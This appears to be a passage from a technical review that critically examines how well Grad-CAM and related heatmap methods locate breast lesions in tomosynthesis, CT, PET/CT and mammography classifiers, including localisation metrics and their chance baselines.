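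Three-dimensional Grad-CAM needs a network whose filters slide through the depth of the stack as well as across each slice. The feature maps are small volumes, and Grad-CAM averages each map's gradients over all three dimensions to get its weight, then adds the weighted maps. The result is one heatmap with one scale, which the reader can scroll through alongside the images.

Networks of this kind need a lot of computation. In *Transformer-based Deep Neural Network for Breast Cancer Classification on Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) estimate that one would take 22.5 minutes to process a stack that a slice-by-slice network processes in five minutes. They write that most DBT systems either assess one slice at a time or merge the stack into a single image.

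### Depth resolution and the choice of slice

A three-dimensional heatmap is coarse in depth, just as an ordinary one is coarse across the image, because the network's last feature maps have low resolution. For example, if a stack has 64 slices 1 mm apart and the network shrinks the depth 16-fold, the last feature maps have only four layers, each 16 mm thick. If only one cell is hot, interpolation spreads its heat up and down until it reaches zero at the centres of the neighbouring cells, 16 mm away, so a lesion 6 mm thick can produce a hot region about 32 mm deep.

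DBT images are also blurred in depth, because the X-ray tube covers only a small arc. On Fuji's Amulet Innovality system in its standard mode, the tube swings 7.5 degrees to each side. In a slice at a distance z from a structure's true depth, the two outermost projections place the structure at positions roughly 2 × tan 7.5° × z = 0.26z apart. For a mass 5 mm wide, these two images overlap up to 19 mm from the true depth, so the mass leaves a faint smear in many slices that do not contain it. The images of a half-millimetre calcification separate after about 2 mm. If a network responds to the smear, heat in those slices is faithful to the network even though the lesion is at a different depth.

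The choice of slice affects how much a heatmap can prove. If a radiologist picks the slice in which the lesion is clearest, the heatmap cannot get the lesion's depth wrong. A random slice would contain the six-slice lesion only one time in ten, so the radiologist has already done much of the work of finding it. If the software picks the slice with the highest score or the hottest heatmap, the choice also tests the network, but the reader will always see a vivid heatmap, even for a normal breast.

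### A transformer over neighbouring slices

Lee and her or his co-authors all work for Lunit, a company that develops AI for medical images.

Their network takes in a slice and some of its neighbours and computes feature maps for each slice separately. A transformer then combines each position with the same position in the neighbouring slices, and afterwards with other positions in its own slice. The last part of the network takes the highest values across the neighbours and produces a cancer score and a heatmap for the slice in question. Each pixel's value in the heatmap is the estimated likelihood that the pixel belongs to a malignant lesion.

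The transformer achieved an AUC of 0.91 on 655 test examinations, 163 of them with cancer, compared with 0.88 for a network that assessed one slice at a time. At a specificity of 80%, the transformer missed 20 cancers and the single-slice network missed 31. The AUC gain was largest for soft-tissue lesions (0.89 to 0.93) and for lesions of up to 2 cm (0.87 to 0.91). Neighbouring slices evidently contain useful information, and a heatmap for a single slice cannot show how much they contributed to the score.

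This heatmap is a trained output and does not use Grad-CAM. Its values have a fixed scale, like those of the New York University ultrasound system. The score and the heatmap are separate outputs computed from the same feature maps, and the heatmap does not show which pixels produced the score. A lesion can also raise the heatmap values on an adjacent slice where it is barely visible, because the network takes the highest values across neighbouring slices.

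For display, Lee and colleagues merged the outputs of all the slices onto a synthetic mammogram, a flat image computed from the DBT data. They show one example, a cancer that the single-slice network had missed. Radiologists had drawn a contour around every cancer in the dataset, in the slice where it was largest, but the paper does not report how often the heat fell inside these contours.

### Lesion shape and the chosen class

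Earlier DBT work used Grad-CAM on ordinary CNNs. *Shape-Based Breast Lesion Classification Using Digital Tomosynthesis Images* (Hussain, Buongiorno and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which Ricciardi and colleagues (2021) trained networks based on AlexNet and VGG-19 to recognise whether a DBT image contained a mass. They compared the heatmaps with radiologists' outlines of the lesions and concluded that the centre of a lesion contributed more to the classification than its branches did. Radiologists often find the branches the most suspicious part. However, a coarse heatmap would also favour the centre, because a thin branch fills only a small part of a heatmap cell.

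Hussain and colleagues trained eight networks to sort cropped DBT images into four classes: regular masses, irregular masses, architectural distortion and no lesion. The best, DenseNet-161, reached a mean AUC of 0.982, and the worst, SqueezeNet, reached 0.771. The 2,525 crops came from only 16 patients. The researchers do not mention splitting the data by patient, and they give the close resemblance between training and validation images as one likely reason for the high scores.

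The heatmap figure shows two images per class, all of which every network classified correctly. DenseNet-121, DenseNet-161 and ResNet-50 highlighted the lesions, while SqueezeNet and VGG-16 did not. Hussain and colleagues conclude that networks that locate lesions poorly also classify less well. SqueezeNet fits this conclusion, but VGG-16 doesn't, because its AUC of 0.966 matched that of DenseNet-121, whose heatmaps they praise.

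VGG-16's heatmaps may have been poor because of Grad-CAM rather than the network itself. VGG-16 was the only one of the eight networks without an averaging step after its last feature maps, so HiResCAM would have been a fairer method for it.

More worryingly, the Grad-CAM heatmaps did not change with the class in a small test in the same paper. The researchers computed a heatmap for each of the four classes on correctly classified images. LIME's heatmaps did change with the class. On an irregular mass, for example, LIME marked part of the lesion as evidence against "no lesion" and the lesion as evidence for "irregular".

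Rescaling could produce this result by making a weak heatmap for "no lesion" as red as a strong one for "irregular". A software error could also produce it, and the maximums before rescaling would help distinguish these causes. Either way, these heatmaps, like Eigen-CAM's, cannot explain why the network chose one class over another.

### Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and LIME on 396 images

Hariadi, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI Techniques for Interpretable Breast Cancer Classification*, recommend Grad-CAM as the best of three heatmap methods for DBT. They trained ResNet-50 on 223 benign and 173 malignant images from a public DBT collection and report 94% accuracy.

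The 94% accuracy is probably too high. Before training, the researchers duplicated images at random until each class had 500. The network classified 141 test images correctly, which implies a test set of 150, or 15% of the 1,000 images after duplication. They apparently split the data after duplicating it, so copies of the same image could have ended up in both the training and test sets.

The paper is also unclear about its inputs. It calls them "super images", a term for slices laid side by side in a grid, but later describes them as two-dimensional slices. The difference matters because a heatmap over a grid could mark the wrong slice as well as the wrong place.

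Hariadi and colleagues compared the methods with two tests that change the image step by step and average the class score along the way. Deletion removes the hottest pixels first, so a low average is good. Insertion adds the hottest pixels first to a blank or blurred image, so a high average is good.

| Method | Deletion, benign | Deletion, malignant | Insertion, benign | Insertion, malignant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
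| Grad-CAM | 0.824 | 0.225 | 0.909 | 0.906 |
| Score-CAM | 0.909 | 0.157 | 0.922 | 0.815 |
| LIME | 0.915 | 0.132 | 0.956 | 0.089 |

Grad-CAM had the highest average insertion score, 0.908, and the paper bases its recommendation on that score. But Grad-CAM had the worst deletion score of the three methods on malignant images, and the deletion scores averaged over both classes were nearly equal (0.523 to 0.533). LIME had the best insertion score on benign images. Its low average insertion score comes entirely from its 0.089 on malignant images. That result is hard to reconcile with its deletion score, because removing the pixels LIME had marked lowered the network's malignant score fastest, yet adding them back hardly raised it. Perhaps the network needs more of the surrounding breast than LIME's few segments include.

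The benign columns are of little use for judging the heatmaps. The benign score stayed high as the hottest pixels were removed, whichever method had chosen them, probably because an emptied image contains nothing suspicious and so looks benign to this network. If so, removing pixels cannot show whether a benign heatmap was right, and averaging the two classes mixes an informative test with an uninformative one. A random heatmap would have been a useful comparison for both classes.

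Hariadi and colleagues also write that Grad-CAM consistently highlighted the lesions with great accuracy. They did not compare the heatmaps with lesion outlines, so this claim is based only on looking at examples.

### Finding architectural distortion

Architectural distortion is a natural target for DBT because overlapping tissue often hides it on a mammogram. It also has no clear boundary, so outlining it is tedious and hard to do consistently. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosis of architectural distortion on digital breast tomosynthesis*, studied 298 women from a hospital in Wenzhou, China, who all had a distortion and a tissue diagnosis. The distortion was malignant in 175 of them.

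The researchers compared two approaches. The first, radiomics, turns an image region into a list of computed features. Radiologists chose the slice with the most obvious distortion in each view and outlined it. Software then computed 107 features per view, describing the region's shape, brightness and texture. A support vector machine classifier used eight of them to estimate the probability of cancer. Its AUC was 0.82 with both views, 0.77 with the CC view alone and 0.72 with the MLO view alone.

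The second approach was a ResNet-50 that received the whole image, without an outline. Its input was the chosen slice and its two neighbours from both views, reduced to 256 × 256 pixels. The AUC was only 0.61, and the network classified 55% of the cases correctly, less than the 59% it would have scored by calling every case malignant. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor performance to the network having to find a subtle abnormality somewhere in the breast with fewer than 300 cases to learn from.

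They nevertheless report, based on a handful of example images, that the network's Grad-CAM heatmaps located the distortion very well. In three of these images, the network was nearly undecided, with scores of 0.54, 0.52 and 0.51. Rescaling would have made the heatmaps vivid even at these scores. The network called two of the three lesions malignant when they were benign, but the heatmaps still highlighted the suspicious area.

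A network that is poor at judging whether a distortion is malignant can still be usable for locating it, because the network may respond strongly to radiating lines without learning which of them indicate cancer. But the radiologists had already picked the slice in which the distortion stood out most, which made it much easier to locate.

Chen and colleagues also applied the trained network to ordinary mammograms of the same women. In the two cases they show, the heatmap highlighted almost all the dense tissue. They think this suggests that the distortion is harder to detect on a mammogram. They may be right, but the network had trained only on DBT slices, so the diffuse heat could equally come from applying it to an unfamiliar kind of image.

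### Grad-CAM as a locator for radiomics

The next study put the heatmaps to work. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Combination of Deep Learning Grad-CAM and Radiomics for Automatic Localization and Diagnosis*, used 292 earlier cases for training and 208 later ones from the same hospital for testing. The procedure has four steps:

1. ResNet-50 processes the chosen slices, and Grad-CAM produces a heatmap with values from 0 to 1.
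2. Software keeps the area with values of at least 0.6 and fills any holes in it.
3. The radiomics software computes its features from this area.
4. The support vector machine turns eight of the features into a probability of cancer.

For comparison, the researchers repeated the last two steps with outlines that two radiologists had drawn. The test AUCs were:

| Type of case | Radiologists' outline | Grad-CAM region |
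|---|---|---|
| All cases | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Distortion alone | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Distortion with any other finding | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| With a mass or dense area | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| With calcifications | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| With both | 0.82 | 0.88 |

Overall, the classifier did as well with the Grad-CAM region as with the radiologists' outline, and the difference of 0.02 was not statistically significant. It was right in 176 of the 208 cases with the Grad-CAM region and in 167 with the outlines. Distortion without any other finding remained the hardest type to diagnose with either region.

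These results measure diagnostic performance, and the paper's only evidence on localisation is example images. It reports neither the overlap between the two regions nor how often the Grad-CAM region contained the distortion. Equal AUCs do not show that the regions match, because two different regions can be equally informative. In one cancer, the radiologists' outline gave a probability of 0.47 and the Grad-CAM region gave 0.64, so the two must have contained noticeably different tissue.

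The study did not compare the heatmap regions with regions of the same size from random parts of the breast. All eight selected features describe brightness and texture rather than shape, and software can measure these anywhere. The women with cancer were also five years older on average, and breast tissue changes with age, so tissue far from the distortion might carry some information about the diagnosis. If random regions reached an AUC of 0.80, the heatmap would have contributed very little, whereas an AUC of 0.60 would be good evidence that Grad-CAM had found something relevant.

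The heatmaps also seem too coarse for the task. ResNet-50 normally reduces a 256-pixel image to an 8 × 8 grid, so if the image covers 20 cm, each cell is 2.5 cm wide. The network takes the CC and MLO slices as six channels of a single input, so it mixes the two views in its first layer. Grad-CAM would therefore give one merged heatmap for both, as with MammoFusion-Net. The paper shows a separate region for each view but does not explain how the researchers obtained it.

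Chen and colleagues hope to develop this into a fully automatic tool. For that, the network would also need to find the right slice, which the current procedure assumes has already been chosen.

### Why a good locator may explain nothing

In this procedure, Grad-CAM explains ResNet-50's score, which the researchers discard. The probability of cancer comes from a different classifier, the support vector machine, and explaining that probability would require showing which of the eight features raised or lowered it. The heatmap contains no information about one of these features, coarseness, which measures how gradually brightness changes from pixel to pixel.

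The two uses also call for different tests. A heatmap used as a locator only has to fall on the lesion; it doesn't have to be faithful to the network. Even Eigen-CAM, which ignores the class, could be an excellent locator. If a network bases its score on a marker in the corner of the image, a heatmap that highlights the marker explains the score well but doesn't help find the lesion. The AUC of 0.84 is therefore no evidence that Grad-CAM shows what ResNet-50 used.

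The region does show the reader exactly which pixels could have influenced the diagnosis, because the support vector machine receives features only from inside it. An ordinary Grad-CAM heatmap cannot guarantee this, since each of its cells draws on a larger patch of the image. If the region misses the distortion, a radiologist can disregard the probability.

### Dedicated breast CT and chest CT

There is very little evidence about heatmaps on CT. Dedicated breast CT offers the most detail, but some of its classifiers do not use CNNs. *A deep learning model based on chest CT* (Sun, Xi and colleagues, 2025) describes one such classifier, by Caballo and colleagues, which combined measurements of the shape and margins of masses in a linear formula and achieved an AUC of 0.90. It has no feature maps, so Grad-CAM does not apply, but the weights in the formula show how much each measurement counted.

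Chest CT differs because the radiologist is usually looking at something other than the breast. *Bilateral-Asymmetry-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning for Breast Cancer Classification on Chest CT* (Cîrlig, Florescu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Park and colleagues that the original reports had missed 64% of the breast cancers visible on earlier chest scans. A heatmap that drew attention to the breast could therefore be useful even if it did not explain the model's prediction.

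Sun and colleagues trained three ResNets on chest CT images from 482 patients, 258 with early breast cancer and 224 with benign masses. The networks distinguished the two with AUCs between 0.962 and 0.965. The median age was 57 in the cancer group and 37 in the benign group, so a network could do well by recognising older tissue. The paper has no heatmaps, which might have helped check for this. Heat spread over the whole breast, or on the chest wall, would have been a reason to investigate.

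ResNet-101 has a published accuracy of 85.9%, a sensitivity of 92.9% and a specificity of 91.7%. Accuracy always lies between sensitivity and specificity if all three use the same cut-off, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or come from a different cut-off.

Cîrlig and colleagues show heatmaps for a classifier modelled on how radiologists compare the left and right breasts. Their dataset had 89 patients, 49 with cancer. Radiologists selected two to seven slices per patient, and in the cancer cases the slices had to include the tumour. Software cropped both breasts from each slice, and a small CNN turned each crop into 256 features. For every slice, the classifier used the average of the left and right features and the absolute difference between them. A weighted average over the slices gave the patient's score.

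The classifier hardly worked. In the main analysis, its AUC was 0.547, and the 95% confidence interval (0.420 to 0.665) included 0.5, the value expected from guessing. It found 29% of the cancers. An earlier analysis had given an AUC of 0.802, but it used the same patients to decide when to stop training and to measure the result. Cîrlig and colleagues deserve credit for repeating the evaluation and making the lower figure their main result.

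The study computed Grad-CAM for the slice with the highest weight, separately for each breast, and added a map of the difference between the two. The heatmaps highlighted soft tissue in the breast, often where the two sides differed. The figures also show that the automatic cropping sometimes cut off part of the breast or included structures inside the chest, so such images have a practical use in finding cropping errors.

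The weights within a patient were nearly equal, which made choosing the slice by weight less meaningful. If four slices have weights of 0.28, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.23, the displayed slice accounts for only 28% of the total weight.

Grad-CAM also has difficulty showing evidence that comes from a difference between the two breasts. Suppose a feature has a value of 5 on the left and 1 on the right, and the classifier treats the difference of 4 as evidence of cancer. Raising the left value increases the difference, so its gradient is positive and the heatmap highlights the left breast. Raising the right value reduces the difference, so its gradient is negative and the ReLU leaves the right breast blank. Neither heatmap shows that the classifier also used the low value on the right.

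Cîrlig and colleagues had no lesion outlines, and they warn against reading the heatmaps as evidence of the tumour's location. They may still have been able to run a cruder check, since the paper lists 31 tumours on the left and 18 on the right. After confirming which side each crop showed, they could have counted how often the hotter crop was on the tumour's side. That would have to happen more than 63% of the time to improve on always choosing the left.

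### PET/CT

PET/CT combines a CT scan with a map of where the body takes up an injected radioactive sugar. Many tumours take up a lot of it and appear as bright spots. In *Deep Learning Using Multiple Degrees of Maximum-Intensity Projection for PET/CT Image Classification*, Takahashi, Fujioka and colleagues (2022) trained a CNN on flat projections of the PET data, in which each pixel shows the brightest point along its line of sight. On 100 test patients, half of whom had breast cancer, a network given projections from four angles reached an AUC of 0.936, compared with 0.918 for the front view alone. The AUCs of five radiologists ranged from 0.872 to 0.967.

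Takahashi and colleagues' paper has no heatmaps. They tried to explain the network's 13 errors by looking at the images. In four false alarms, both nipples had taken up sugar, but one was missing from some projections. They suspect that the bright heart hid it and that the network mistook the other nipple for a tumour. A heatmap highlighting that nipple would have supported this explanation. The researchers list visualising the network as future work.

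Grad-CAM would be hard to interpret here because the network merges the projections into the three colour channels of one image, so a heatmap from its last layer would cover all four angles at once. A hot spot at the position of the nipple in the front view could equally come from whatever lies at that position in the side view. Covering the nipple in one projection at a time and recording the change in the score would avoid this ambiguity.

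## How often heatmaps fall on the lesion

Most of the studies so far judged their heatmaps by eye, often on a few selected examples. Scoring every cancer in a test set against a lesion outline avoids this selection, but few researchers do it. Five of the 14 mammography studies that Pesapane and colleagues reviewed relied on visual judgement alone. Reported scores range from 0.04 to 0.85, partly because they measure different things.

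### Measures of location

The simplest measure is the pointing game, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced for everyday photographs in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. Software finds the highest point of the heatmap. If that point lies on an object of the chosen class, the heatmap scores a hit, and otherwise a miss:

hit rate = hits / (hits + misses)

Zhang and colleagues also accepted points up to 15 pixels outside the object, because the CAM heatmaps in their comparison were only 7 cells across on the shorter side. On such a coarse grid, the peak can land just outside an object even when the hottest cell overlaps it.

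The pointing game needs no cut-off, but it uses only the heatmap's highest point. A heatmap that is almost equally hot all over the breast scores a hit if its peak happens to fall on the lesion, while one with its second-highest peak on the lesion scores a miss.

The Dice coefficient compares areas. Researchers choose a cut-off and treat everything above it as the hot area A. With B as the area inside the lesion outline,

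Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

where |A ∩ B| is the area that A and B share. Suppose a lesion covers 100 pixels, the hot area covers 400, and they share 80. Dice is then 2 × 80 / (100 + 400) = 0.32. If the heatmap's highest point is among the 80 shared pixels, the same heatmap scores a hit in the pointing game. Even if the hot area contained the whole lesion, Dice would only rise to 0.40, because the hot area is four times too large. Grad-CAM's cells are often wider than a small cancer, so its Dice scores can stay low however well the heat is centred.

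Two measures give this heatmap different scores. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by the lesion and the hot area divided by the total area they cover together, which is 80/420 = 0.19. Coverage is the share of the lesion that is hot, which is 80/100 = 0.80. Coverage does not penalize excess heat, so a heatmap that is hot over the entire breast covers 100% of every lesion.

Once the cut-off is fixed, none of these area measures depends on how hot each pixel is. The share of heat inside the lesion does. It is the sum of the heatmap values inside the lesion outline divided by the sum over the whole breast. Suppose a lesion takes up 1% of the breast and receives 10% of the heat. It has 10/1 = 10 units of heat per unit of area, while the rest of the breast has 90/99 = 0.91. Pixel for pixel, the lesion is about 11 times as hot as its background. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps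 Fail Dense Breasts?*, expresses this ratio in bits:

bits = log₂ [ (E / π) / ((1 − E) / (1 − π)) ]

Here E is the lesion's share of the heat and π is its share of the breast's area. Each bit is a doubling of the ratio, so a ratio of 11 is about 3.5 bits. Jaheen also mixes a little uniform heat into every heatmap, so a lesion that had no heat scores about −6.7 bits instead of minus infinity.

In *Solving the Needle-in-a-Haystack Problem in Mammography Vision-Language Model*, Jeon, Brown-Mulry and colleagues (2026) use average precision alongside the pointing game. Average precision doesn't require choosing a cut-off, because it averages the share of the hot area that lies inside the lesion across all possible cut-offs. They report that a patch-selection step built into their model located lesions better than Grad-CAM did, but they had used radiologists' boxes to help train that step.

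### What chance alone would score

A hit rate of 0.40 is impressive if a random point would hit 3% of the time and worthless if it would hit 40% of the time. For the pointing game, the chance level on one image is

chance level = area of the lesion plus its tolerance zone / area of the breast

The tolerance zone matters a great deal for small lesions. The median lesion in Jaheen's dataset covered 1.3% of the breast, which would make a round lesion about 17 mm across in a breast of 180 cm². Jaheen also accepts points up to 5 mm outside the lesion, which widens the target to 27 mm and raises the hit rate expected by chance from 1.3% to 3.2%. Jaheen's Grad-CAM hit rates, 44% in dense breasts and 58% in others, are well above that.

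Evenly spread heat scores 0 on the ratio in bits, so the chance level is 0 for a lesion of any size. The maximum score, however, depends on the lesion's size. With Jaheen's correction, a perfect heatmap would score about 13 bits for a lesion that fills 1% of the breast and 10 bits for one that fills 10%.

A random point is also a rather weak baseline. Zhang and colleagues tested a rule that always points at the centre of the photograph. It scored 69.5% on one dataset, where it beat one of the heatmap methods, and 27.7% on another. Lesions also tend to occur in certain places, and Jaheen cites work in which a map of typical lesion locations outscored trained classifiers. A heatmap method should at least beat such a map before anyone credits it with finding individual lesions.

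### Three heatmap methods on one network

The clearest test of Grad-CAM on mammograms is *Quantitative evaluation of Saliency-Based Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) methods* (Cerekci, Alis and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected screening mammograms of 2,992 women from three university hospitals. Half of the women had pathology-proven cancer, including masses, calcifications and combinations of the two. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on mammograms from 2,244 of the women and tested it on those from the other 748.

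The network received the CC and MLO views of a breast together, each at 512 × 512 pixels. Its training labels gave only the presence or absence of cancer. Three breast radiologists, working together with the pathology reports at hand, drew boxes around the cancers in both views. The researchers then played the pointing game with a tolerance of 15 pixels:

| Heatmap method | Hit rate, all cancers | Hit rate, cancers the network detected |
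|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.35 | 0.36 |

Even the best method put its peak outside the box in about six out of ten cases. The classifier performed moderately well. It found 69% of the cancers, and 88% of its positive results were correct. The results section gives its accuracy as 80% and the discussion as 88%, but only 80% fits the other two figures.

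The columns are nearly identical. Grad-CAM's hit rate, for example, was 0.41 both for all cancers and for the 69% that the network detected, so it must have been about the same for the cancers the network missed (between 0.38 and 0.44, allowing for rounding). A peak on the lesion therefore does not indicate that the network recognised the cancer. Rescaling may be part of the reason, since it produces a peak even when the evidence for cancer is very weak.

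Cerekci and colleagues do not give a chance level, and it is hard to estimate without the box sizes. If the breast fills half of the 512 × 512 image, the chance level with the 15-pixel tolerance would be about 6% for a box 60 pixels wide, making 0.41 nearly seven times chance. For a box 150 pixels wide, the chance level would be about 25%, making 0.41 less than twice chance. The paper also illustrates a 60-pixel tolerance, which would raise the chance level for the smaller box to 22%.

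The way the network combines the two views may have lowered the hit rates. It takes the views as channels of one input, as the tomosynthesis network of Chen and colleagues does, so Grad-CAM produces a single heatmap for both. Cerekci and colleagues scored each view separately but do not describe how they obtained a heatmap for each. If they laid the same heatmap over both views, its peak could hit both boxes only when the cancer lay at nearly the same position in both images. A network that located every cancer in one view might then score little more than 0.5.

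The ranking of the three methods is also uncertain, because the paper reports no statistically significant difference between them. This is surprising, since a gap between 0.41 and 0.30 would normally be significant with roughly 374 cancers, the number that a balanced test set of 748 women should contain.

Some misses are also less serious than they sound. In one example, all three peaks fell on normal tissue, but Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ also showed raised values inside the box, so a radiologist looking at the whole of either heatmap might have noticed the lesion.

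Cerekci and colleagues conclude that heatmaps often do not adequately show how a network reaches its decisions. Their data support only the narrower claim that the heatmap's peak often misses the cancer, which can happen even when the heatmap accurately shows which parts of the image the network used.

### Four published systems on Finnish mammograms

In *Saliency of breast lesions in breast cancer detection using artificial intelligence*, Pertuz, Ortega and colleagues (2023) tested systems that other groups had built. They collected mammograms of 191 women whose cancers were found at screening in Tampere, Finland, between 2015 and 2017, and of 191 healthy women matched by age, screening year and type of machine. A radiologist with more than 20 years of experience and a resident together outlined the lesions in 370 of the 382 images of affected breasts. The other 12 images did not show the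 lesion clearly.

The four systems were End2End, trained first on small patches and then on whole mammograms; DMV-CNN, designed for several views; and GMIC and GLAM, which pick out suspicious regions and analyze them more closely. The researchers computed Grad-CAM heatmaps for all four and measured how much the heatmaps overlapped with the outlines.

| System | AUC reported by its developers | AUC on the Finnish images | Median Dice |
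|---|---|---|---|
| End2End | 0.950 | 0.688 | 0.042 |
| DMV-CNN | 0.886 | 0.571 | 0.380 |
| GMIC | 0.930 | 0.571 | 0.291 |
| GLAM | 0.882 | 0.528 | 0.108 |

The paper's abstract gives End2End's AUC as 0.694 and the lowest AUC as 0.525, but its results table gives 0.688 and 0.528. These differences are too small to matter. The table describing the women has a more serious discrepancy, listing 143 with cancer and 143 without instead of 191 of each.

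The Dice scores are low even though software tried different cut-offs for each lesion and kept the one that gave the largest overlap with the outline. The heatmap in the earlier example had a Dice of 0.32. If a higher cut-off shrank its hot area to 120 pixels, 60 of them on the lesion, Dice would rise to 2 × 60 / (100 + 120) = 0.55, and the researchers would record that higher score. Nobody could choose the cut-off this way for a new patient, because it requires knowing where the lesion is.

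End2End's Dice score of 0.042 is very poor. Marking the entire image as hot gives a Dice of 2f / (1 + f) for a lesion that covers a fraction f of the image. If a typical lesion covered about 2% of the image, this would give about 0.04, so End2End's heatmaps would do no better than marking everything.

Pertuz and colleagues expected the heatmaps to highlight the lesions. They conclude instead that successful systems draw on large regions of the breast and do not rely mainly on lesions. This is possible, since other researchers have predicted future cancers from the texture of the whole breast before any lesion was visible, and End2End's heatmaps highlighted large areas. But the heatmaps could also be wrong, or the classifiers could have failed on these images.

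End2End's heatmaps may well be faulty. Its developers trained it on patches that contained findings, so it would be odd if lesions hardly affected its scores. Grad-CAM's averaging can also highlight the wrong area in some networks. Pertuz and colleagues used only one heatmap method and did not check it against the classifiers' scores. Their conclusion would be much stronger if they had covered each lesion in the images with ordinary tissue, run the systems again, and found that End2End's scores hardly changed.

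The bigger problem with the other three systems is that their AUCs were between 0.53 and 0.57, so they could barely tell images with cancer from images without. Because they mostly failed to recognise the lesions, there is little reason to expect their heatmaps to highlight the lesions, and those heatmaps cannot show how a successful system works. The conditions were harder than in the developers' own tests because Pertuz and colleagues matched the women by age, excluded those with earlier breast surgery or cancer, and scored each image separately, whereas the developers had reported results per patient.

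Comparing detected with missed cancers would have helped test this explanation. Cerekci and colleagues made that comparison and found almost no difference in hit rates. Their result counts somewhat against the explanation, although they used a different network.

The paper also suggests that there may be a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, since the best classifier had the lowest overlap. Four systems are too few to establish this, and GLAM does not fit the pattern because it had the lowest AUC and the second-lowest overlap.

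Pertuz and colleagues conclude that a system can be useful for sorting mammograms into likely normal and suspicious even if, for whatever reason, it doesn't locate the tumour well, so developers should report detection and localisation separately.

### One classifier, five heatmap methods

Researchers can change the heatmap method while keeping the trained classifier, as Sampaio and Cordeiro (2023) did with GMIC in *Improving Mass Detection in Mammography Images*. They retrained GMIC on 1,978 mammograms from VinDr-Mammo, labeled only "mass" or "normal". This is called weakly supervised learning because the network never receives a lesion's location. On 474 test images, half of them with a mass, the standard version reached an AUC of 0.87.

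The researchers then turned the heatmaps of the images with masses into regions and compared these with the radiologists' boxes. A region counted as correct if its IoU with the box exceeded 0.3, which corresponds to a Dice coefficient of about 0.46. GMIC also uses a heatmap during training to decide which parts of the image to examine closely, so they trained three versions with different methods. The table gives the share of masses found, with the number of false regions per image in brackets:

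| Method used for testing | Trained with CAM | Trained with Grad-CAM++ | Trained with XGrad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.69 (1.55) | 0.71 (2.89) | 0.64 (0.75) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.60 (0.63) | 0.13 (0.06) | 0.60 (0.43) |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.67 (1.43) | 0.65 (1.12) | 0.70 (0.88) |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.68 (1.05) | 0.13 (0.06) | 0.60 (0.42) |
| LayerCAM | 0.68 (1.62) | 0.67 (1.59) | 0.72 (4.19) |

For the version trained with Grad-CAM++, the share of masses found ranges from 0.13 to 0.71 across five heatmap methods. All five use the same trained weights, so the variation comes from the methods, not from what the classifier had learned. Someone who tried only Grad-CAM would have concluded that this network largely ignores masses.

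That finding complicates the result from Pertuz and colleagues, who judged GMIC by Grad-CAM alone. The retrained GMIC was also a much better classifier than the one they tested, and most of the heatmap methods applied to it could mark more than half of the masses. The choice of heatmap method and GMIC's poor transfer to Finnish images may therefore both have contributed to its low overlap in their study.

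The shares of masses found mean little without the number of false regions per image, shown in brackets. LayerCAM found the highest share, 0.72, but marked more than four false regions per image. Sampaio and Cordeiro prefer the combination that found 0.70 with 0.88 false regions per image, which seems sensible. They counted false regions only on images that contained a mass, so the table does not show how many a radiologist would have to dismiss on normal mammograms, which make up the great majority in screening.

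### Studies with higher scores

*Identifying clinically relevant findings in breast cancer using deep learning* reports hit rates of 0.64 and 0.56 on VinDr-Mammo for two heatmap methods other than Grad-CAM. Both rates are well above those of Cerekci and colleagues. A window of 256 × 256 pixels moves across the full-resolution mammogram in steps of 48 pixels, and a CNN scores each window for masses, calcifications and other findings. The first method smooths these scores over neighbouring windows to form the heatmap. The second hides random parts of each window 2,560 times and measures how closely the network's internal features and its score change together.

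The CNN was trained on radiologists' boxes, so the study in effect tests a detector. Its hit rates are weak evidence of how often post-hoc heatmaps fall on the lesion when a classifier is trained only on whole-image labels.

The results also vary widely by type of finding. With the window scores, the hit rate was 0.77 for suspicious calcifications, 0.52 for masses and 0.27 for asymmetries. The heatmaps missed all 24 architectural distortions. A hit also required a peak score of at least 25%, and raising this threshold to 50% cut the hit rate for masses to 0.27.

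The paper's averages of 0.64 and 0.56 appear to be too high. It describes them as means weighted by the number of cases, but its figures for each finding give 0.50 (227 hits in 456 cases) for the window scores and 0.44 for the other heatmap. The paper also compares its 0.52 for masses with Cerekci and colleagues' 0.41 as if that study had covered only masses, which it did not.

In *Annotation-efficient, patch-based, explainable deep learning using curriculum method for breast cancer detection*, Camurdan, Tanyel and colleagues (2025) tested whether training with lesion boxes moves heatmaps towards the lesion. Several of them had also worked on the study by Cerekci and colleagues. The baseline network trained only on whole images. Three other versions trained first on small patches chosen with the help of radiologists' boxes, then on larger patches, and finally on whole mammograms. They used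 20%, 40% and 100% of the available boxes.

| Training | Coverage, 494 test women | Coverage, 4,276 women from another hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Whole images only | 60.3% | 57.2% |
| 20% of the boxes | 62.1% | 60.5% |
| 40% of the boxes | 62.3% | 61.0% |
| All boxes | 64.2% | 62.9% |

Each figure is an average over ten training runs, and the researchers measured coverage only in women with cancer. The gain of about four percentage points between the first and last rows is larger than the variation between runs (a standard deviation of one to two points), and a similar gain appeared at the second hospital, so boxes probably help, but only a little. In one published example, the baseline network missed a cancer and its heatmap highlighted the nipple, while the heatmap from the version with 20% of the boxes highlighted the lesion.

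The absolute figures are harder to interpret. Camurdan and colleagues describe 100% coverage as excellent explainability, but a heatmap that is hot over the whole breast would also achieve it. They counted only the heatmap's "top pixels" as hot and do not state how many that was. Coverage of 60% would be a good result if they kept the hottest 10% of the breast, because random heat would then cover about 10% of a lesion, but it would be barely better than chance if they kept the hottest half.

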